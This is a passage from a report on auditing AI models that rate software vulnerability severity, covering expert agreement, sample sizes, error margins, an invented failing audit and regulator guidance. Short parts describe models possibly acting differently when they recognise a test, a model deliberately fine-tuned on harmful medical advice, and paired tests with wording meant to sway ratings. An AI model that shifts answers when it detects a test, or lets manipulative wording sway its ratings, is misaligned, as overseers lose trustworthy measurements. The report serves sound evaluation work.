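A single expert's rating is a weak reference. In a small test described in the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), inspectors drew 72 flaws at random and divided them among three of their own cybersecurity specialists so that each flaw would be scored twice under CVSS 3.1. The specialists finished scoring 69 flaws and chose the same vector for only 8 of them (12%).

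NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score, so its analysts may agree more often. The figure also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Two people who agree on each metric 77% of the time would match on all eight for about 12% of flaws if their disagreements were independent, and different vectors can still give the same severity level. An audit should therefore measure how often the experts agree on whatever the decision depends on, usually the severity level.

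The experts' first ratings are worth keeping because the kappa between the two experts is calculated from them. The fair comparison is between that kappa and the model's kappa with each expert's first ratings. The agreed label contains less of either expert's random error, so a model can match it more often than the experts match each other without being better at rating severity.

The experts can also rate each flaw twice, first after reading only what the model read, and again after looking at the source code, the settings and anything else they can find. If their rating changes, the model probably lacked a fact. If it doesn't, the model had the same facts and misjudged them.

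### How many flaws to check

Suppose a model rated 10,000 flaws last quarter, 3,000 of them High or Critical and 7,000 lower. The team draws 300 at random from each group. The experts judge 210 flaws in the higher-rated sample and 9 in the lower-rated sample to be serious (High or Critical).

Scaling up the sample counts gives about 2,100 serious flaws in the higher-rated group and 210 in the lower-rated group. The model therefore missed about 9% of all serious flaws (210 of 2,310), although only 3% of the flaws it rated lower were serious. These estimates are rough because the lower-rated sample contained only nine serious flaws. The 95% interval for the 3% figure is 1.4% to 5.6%, so the model may have missed from about 4% to 16% of all serious flaws.

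The team also has to weight the two groups by their real sizes. The model judged urgency correctly for 70% of one sample and 97% of the other, and those groups make up 30% and 70% of the queue. The unweighted average is 83.5%, but the figure for the whole queue is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 97% = 88.9%.

If the experts check 300 lower-rated flaws and find none serious, the true share of serious flaws is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the share were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no serious flaws only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Dividing 3 by the number checked approximates this limit, so 100 flaws give a limit of 3% and 600 give 0.5%. Even 1% of 7,000 flaws would be 70 serious ones. The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every serious flaw they see.

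For an accuracy figure, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of flaws)

With 240 cases and accuracy near 50%, as in *Narratives Mislead*, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. Halving it takes four times as many cases. The margin for a single severity level is much wider. That study had 25 Low reports, and for an accuracy near 50% on 25 cases, the margin is about 20 points either way.

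Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing such tests, re-examined a public leaderboard of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

A team comparing two models should test both on the same flaws, as the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) assumes. Suppose that on 30% of flaws, one model rates severity correctly and the other doesn't. By the standard calculation for paired data, the team would need about 230 flaws for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference in accuracy, and about 930 for a 5-point difference. Testing each model on its own set of flaws would take about 390 per model to detect the 10-point difference.

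All these numbers hold only if the flaws are independent, and flaws from the same vendor batch are not. If 300 flaws come in batches of six and errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, they are about as informative as 86 independent flaws (300 / (1 + 5 × 0.5)). Finding no serious flaws among the 300 would then rule out only a share of serious flaws above about 3.5%.

The audit mainly requires expert time. If each rating takes ten minutes, two experts need 200 hours in total to rate 600 flaws. A team without that much time could start with 100 lower-rated flaws and accept the 3% limit.

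### What to report

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy by level | Of the flaws that the experts put at each level, the share that the model put there too |
| Signed error | The model's score minus the reference score, averaged over all flaws and at each level |
| Misses by two or more levels | The share of flaws, with over-rating and under-rating counted separately |
| Kappa | The model's kappa with each expert, next to the experts' kappa with each other |
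| Repeated-run changes | The share of flaws whose level changes across identical runs |
| Calibration | For each band of stated probability, the share of ratings that were right or of flaws that attackers exploited |

An audit report should also count refusals and unusable answers. In *Narratives Mislead*, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate 70 of the 240 reports when given only basic instructions. Its accuracy was 19% with unusable answers counted as errors and 35% with them left out. A buyer who saw only the second figure would not know that someone had to rate the reports without usable answers by hand.

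Signed errors are also useful for individual metrics. The same study ranks each metric's values by severity, such as None, Low and High for Confidentiality, so an auditor can see which metric raised or lowered a score. If Privileges Required causes most of the over-rating, for example, the team can ask the people who write its reports to state what access an attacker needs.

Exploitation forecasts need a different check because attacks are rare. Suppose a model gives 2,000 flaws an average 1% chance of being exploited within 30 days. If the forecasts are accurate, attackers should exploit about 20 of the flaws, give or take 9. If they exploit 60, the forecasts were too low on average, even though nobody can tell which individual forecasts were wrong.

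### An audit that fails at 86% accuracy

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a model's ratings of 600 flaws drawn at random from the queue of the team that patches High and Critical flaws within seven days. The rows show the severity level the experts agreed on, and the columns show the level the model gave.

| Experts' level | Model: Critical | Model: High | Model: Medium | Model: Low | Same level |
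|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (40) | 22 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 55% |
| High (120) | 8 | 84 | 26 | 2 | 70% |
| Medium (320) | 0 | 14 | 300 | 6 | 94% |
| Low (120) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 108 | 90% |

The team had set three limits in advance:

- At least 80% of ratings must be at the right level. The model reached 86% (514 of 600).
- The average signed error must be within a quarter of a level either way. It was −0.05 levels.
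- The model must rate no more than 10% of serious flaws below High. It did so for 36 of 160, or 22.5%.

The model fails on the third limit. Sampling error doesn't explain the result, since the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 30%.

Overall accuracy looked good because nearly three quarters of the flaws were Medium or Low, and the model rated 93% of those correctly. The average signed error was close to zero because the model overrated minor flaws and underrated dangerous ones, and these errors offset each other. Kappa with the agreed label was 0.77, which would also look respectable on its own.

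The team might still be able to use the model in a narrower role. If a person reviewed every flaw the model rated Medium and corrected the mistakes, only 4 of the 160 serious flaws would still wait for the monthly update. But that person would have to read 57% of the queue.

The limits should reflect that under-rating a flaw usually does more harm than over-rating one. A single accuracy limit treats the two as equal.

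### Changing one thing at a time

Auditing a model on ordinary vulnerabilities shows how often its severity ratings are wrong, but seldom why. A paired test can help find the cause by giving the model two versions of a report that differ in one respect. Someone may write a report to sway the rating, so the test should vary the details most likely to do that.

| What changes | Example of the added or altered text | Correct response |
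|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Alarmingly, …" before the same description | Same vector |
| Claimed impact | "This could bring down the whole company", with no evidence | Same vector |
| Reporter's reputation | A famous researcher instead of a first-time reporter | Same vector |
| User's hopes | "We'd rather not have another Critical this month" | Same vector |
| A relevant fact | "Needs an ordinary account" instead of "needs no account" | Privileges Required changes from None to Low |

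The last row is needed because a model that ignores every change would pass the first four tests perfectly. The tester also has to make sure that the first four changes add no real evidence, since that could justify a different answer.

Shahriar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on reputation, but for finding vulnerabilities rather than rating them. They told models that the code's author was either a principal security engineer formerly of Google's Project Zero or a newly hired junior developer. Mistral Small 3's detection rate for vulnerable C and C++ functions was 24 percentage points lower when the code was attributed to the engineer, while GPT-5.2's was about 4 points higher.

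Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate changed by less than one point, but some individual answers changed. It missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was the engineer and 15 only when the author was the junior developer. The researchers conclude that reputation had two opposite effects that cancelled out, but random variation between runs would also produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction.

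Running the same prompt twice and counting the changed answers can separate an effect of reputation from random variation. Reputation probably had no effect if about 27 answers change between the identical runs, but it did if only five change.

The researchers tested for a lean in one direction with McNemar's exact test, which excludes pairs with the same answer and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Claude's split of 12 to 15 is unremarkable, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.7. For GPT-5.2's split of 5 to 23, that probability is about 0.001.

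Such a test needs more than one wording. Llama 3.3's detection rate differed by 18 points between the security engineer and the junior developer. It differed by 46 points between a long-time contributor known for efficient code and a first-time contributor known for inefficient code, although that contrast has even less to do with security. A team that tried only the first pair would have greatly underestimated the effect.

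### Repeating the audit after a change

A team may not know when its model has changed, because providers sometimes update a model without renaming it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A team should have its model rate the same set of flaws again on a regular schedule, as well as after the team's own changes.

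Kaplan's paper concerns safety-related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, but its method also applies to severity ratings. Before an update, the tester compares two samples of answers from the same model to measure how much results vary by chance. After the update, the tester puts the same questions to the new version and checks whether its answers differ from the old ones by more than chance variation. Paraphrases of one question count as one case, because their answers tend to be right or wrong together.

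A team that reports "no change" should also report how large a change its test could have missed. Suppose a team reruns 300 flaws after an update, and 15 correct ratings become wrong while 15 wrong ones become correct. Measured accuracy is the same, but the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points either way, so the new version could be 3 points worse without the test detecting it.

Kaplan also tested the method on models that had been deliberately altered. Training Qwen3.5-9B on partly harmful medical advice hardly affected its answers when it reasoned first, even with three quarters of the advice harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Organisations often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, but a severity audit done with full reasoning may not hold for these cheaper settings, so the team should audit each setting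 it uses.

In the same experiments, the change affected some kinds of behaviour but not others, so a single overall score would not have shown it. This is another reason to compare results by severity level after an update.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan got much the same results from the questions that looked most like tests as from the others, but could not rule the problem out. Auditors can reduce the risk by sending sample flaws through the normal system, mixed with real ones.

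### How published studies measure up

Few published studies would satisfy this procedure. In a November 2026 review, Ullah and colleagues scored 23 studies on six aspects of quality, giving 1 for fully met, 0.5 for partly met and 0 for not met. The studies averaged 0.93 for stating clear objectives, 0.72 for using suitable measures and baselines, and 0.52 for reporting results clearly and reproducibly. Only six fully met the reporting criterion.

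The review calls reproducibility the weakest dimension, but it scored the discussion of limitations even lower, at 0.41, and only four studies fully met that standard. Buyers who read a paper's headline accuracy will often have to work out for themselves where it doesn't apply.

The studies are also hard to compare because some report how often the severity level was right, others report the average error in the score, and none report both. Twelve of the 23 included some form of explanation for the model's output, but none tested the explanations on analysts, so these studies don't support a vendor's claim that explainable ratings help.

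Only one person screened the studies for the review, so there is no measure of whether a second reviewer would have chosen the same ones. Its main recommendations are still sound. Researchers should test on newer flaws than they train on, publish their prompts and code, and report calibration and ranking against tools such as EPSS. The review also calls for an experiment with analysts, a public benchmark with a fixed period for observing exploitation, and a comparison of the cost and privacy of hosted and local models.

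### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Official guidance mostly covers how to evaluate AI models in general, and lets the buyer decide what result is good enough. US law directs NIST to assign severity metrics to vulnerabilities in open-source software, but the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General points out that the law doesn't require CVSS or even a score. The office also found no statute that specifies how the NVD should be run or what results it should produce.

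NIST has published several documents on testing AI:

- A draft on benchmark tests of language models, AI 800-2, is for voluntary use. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge."
- AI 800-3 covers the statistics of uncertainty in test results. NIST describes it as relevant to people who buy AI systems as well as those who build them.
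- A draft from August 2026 sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST (2026) invited comments from procurement specialists and other users of evaluation reports.

The August draft is the closest fit for a severity audit because it starts from an organisation's own objectives. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results, the two things a buyer of a severity tool most needs to know.

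NIST also has a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, which would solve the problem of memorised scores. But the programme is starting with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Future rules for the NVD could be more specific. MeriTalk's *NIST Wants to Modernize National Vulnerability Database for AI Age* reports that one aim of NIST's August request for comment was greater transparency.

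Until such rules exist, buyers can put their requirements in the contract. The most useful requirements are notice before the model changes, access to the eight metric values behind each score, and the right to run an audit and publish the results. Buyers should also ask how many cases any accuracy claim is based on, and for the figures on under-rated vulnerabilities.

### Who should do the auditing

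Developers know their models best and can test them on far more flaws than a customer can. But developers benefit from good results and decide which flaws to include and which figures to publish. Hiring an outside firm to rate the flaws only partly solves this problem, because the developer may still choose the sample. Anthropic's public dashboard gives outsiders more ratings to check than most developers provide, but it has the same weakness.

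The customer, or someone working for them, should therefore draw the sample. The experts who rate it should have no stake in the outcome, which excludes the model's developer, the vendor of the flawed software and the researcher who reported the flaw. Small organisations could share the cost by using a common sample of flaws in software they all use, since base scores don't depend on the organisation.

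A government body can also act as an independent auditor, as the Inspector General's office did when it had its own specialists rescore flaws. But independence isn't sufficient. The inspectors report that an AI model was about as inconsistent as their specialists, but they don't name the model or give its results, so nobody else can repeat the test or learn whether a newer model does better.

NIST officials argued that a second, independent rating is worthwhile because the organisations submitting flaws may be biased when they score them. The inspectors replied that NIST had given no evidence of bias. They recommended that NIST do less scoring, which they estimated would free about $800,000 for better use over two years.

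The large backlog makes it hard to justify scoring every flaw twice, but the inspectors found that two specialists seldom choose the same vector, which is a reason to keep some second ratings. NIST could rescore a random 1,000 flaws a year, about 2% of the number its analysts enriched in 2025. That would measure overall agreement with submitters to within about 3 percentage points and give auditors a public set of independent labels.

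Those labels would have to come from people working without a model's suggestions. If the AI agents that NIST is building to enrich records also propose severity scores, an audit that compares a model with the NVD may partly measure how well two models agree. Auditors should record how each reference label was produced and leave out any that a model helped write.
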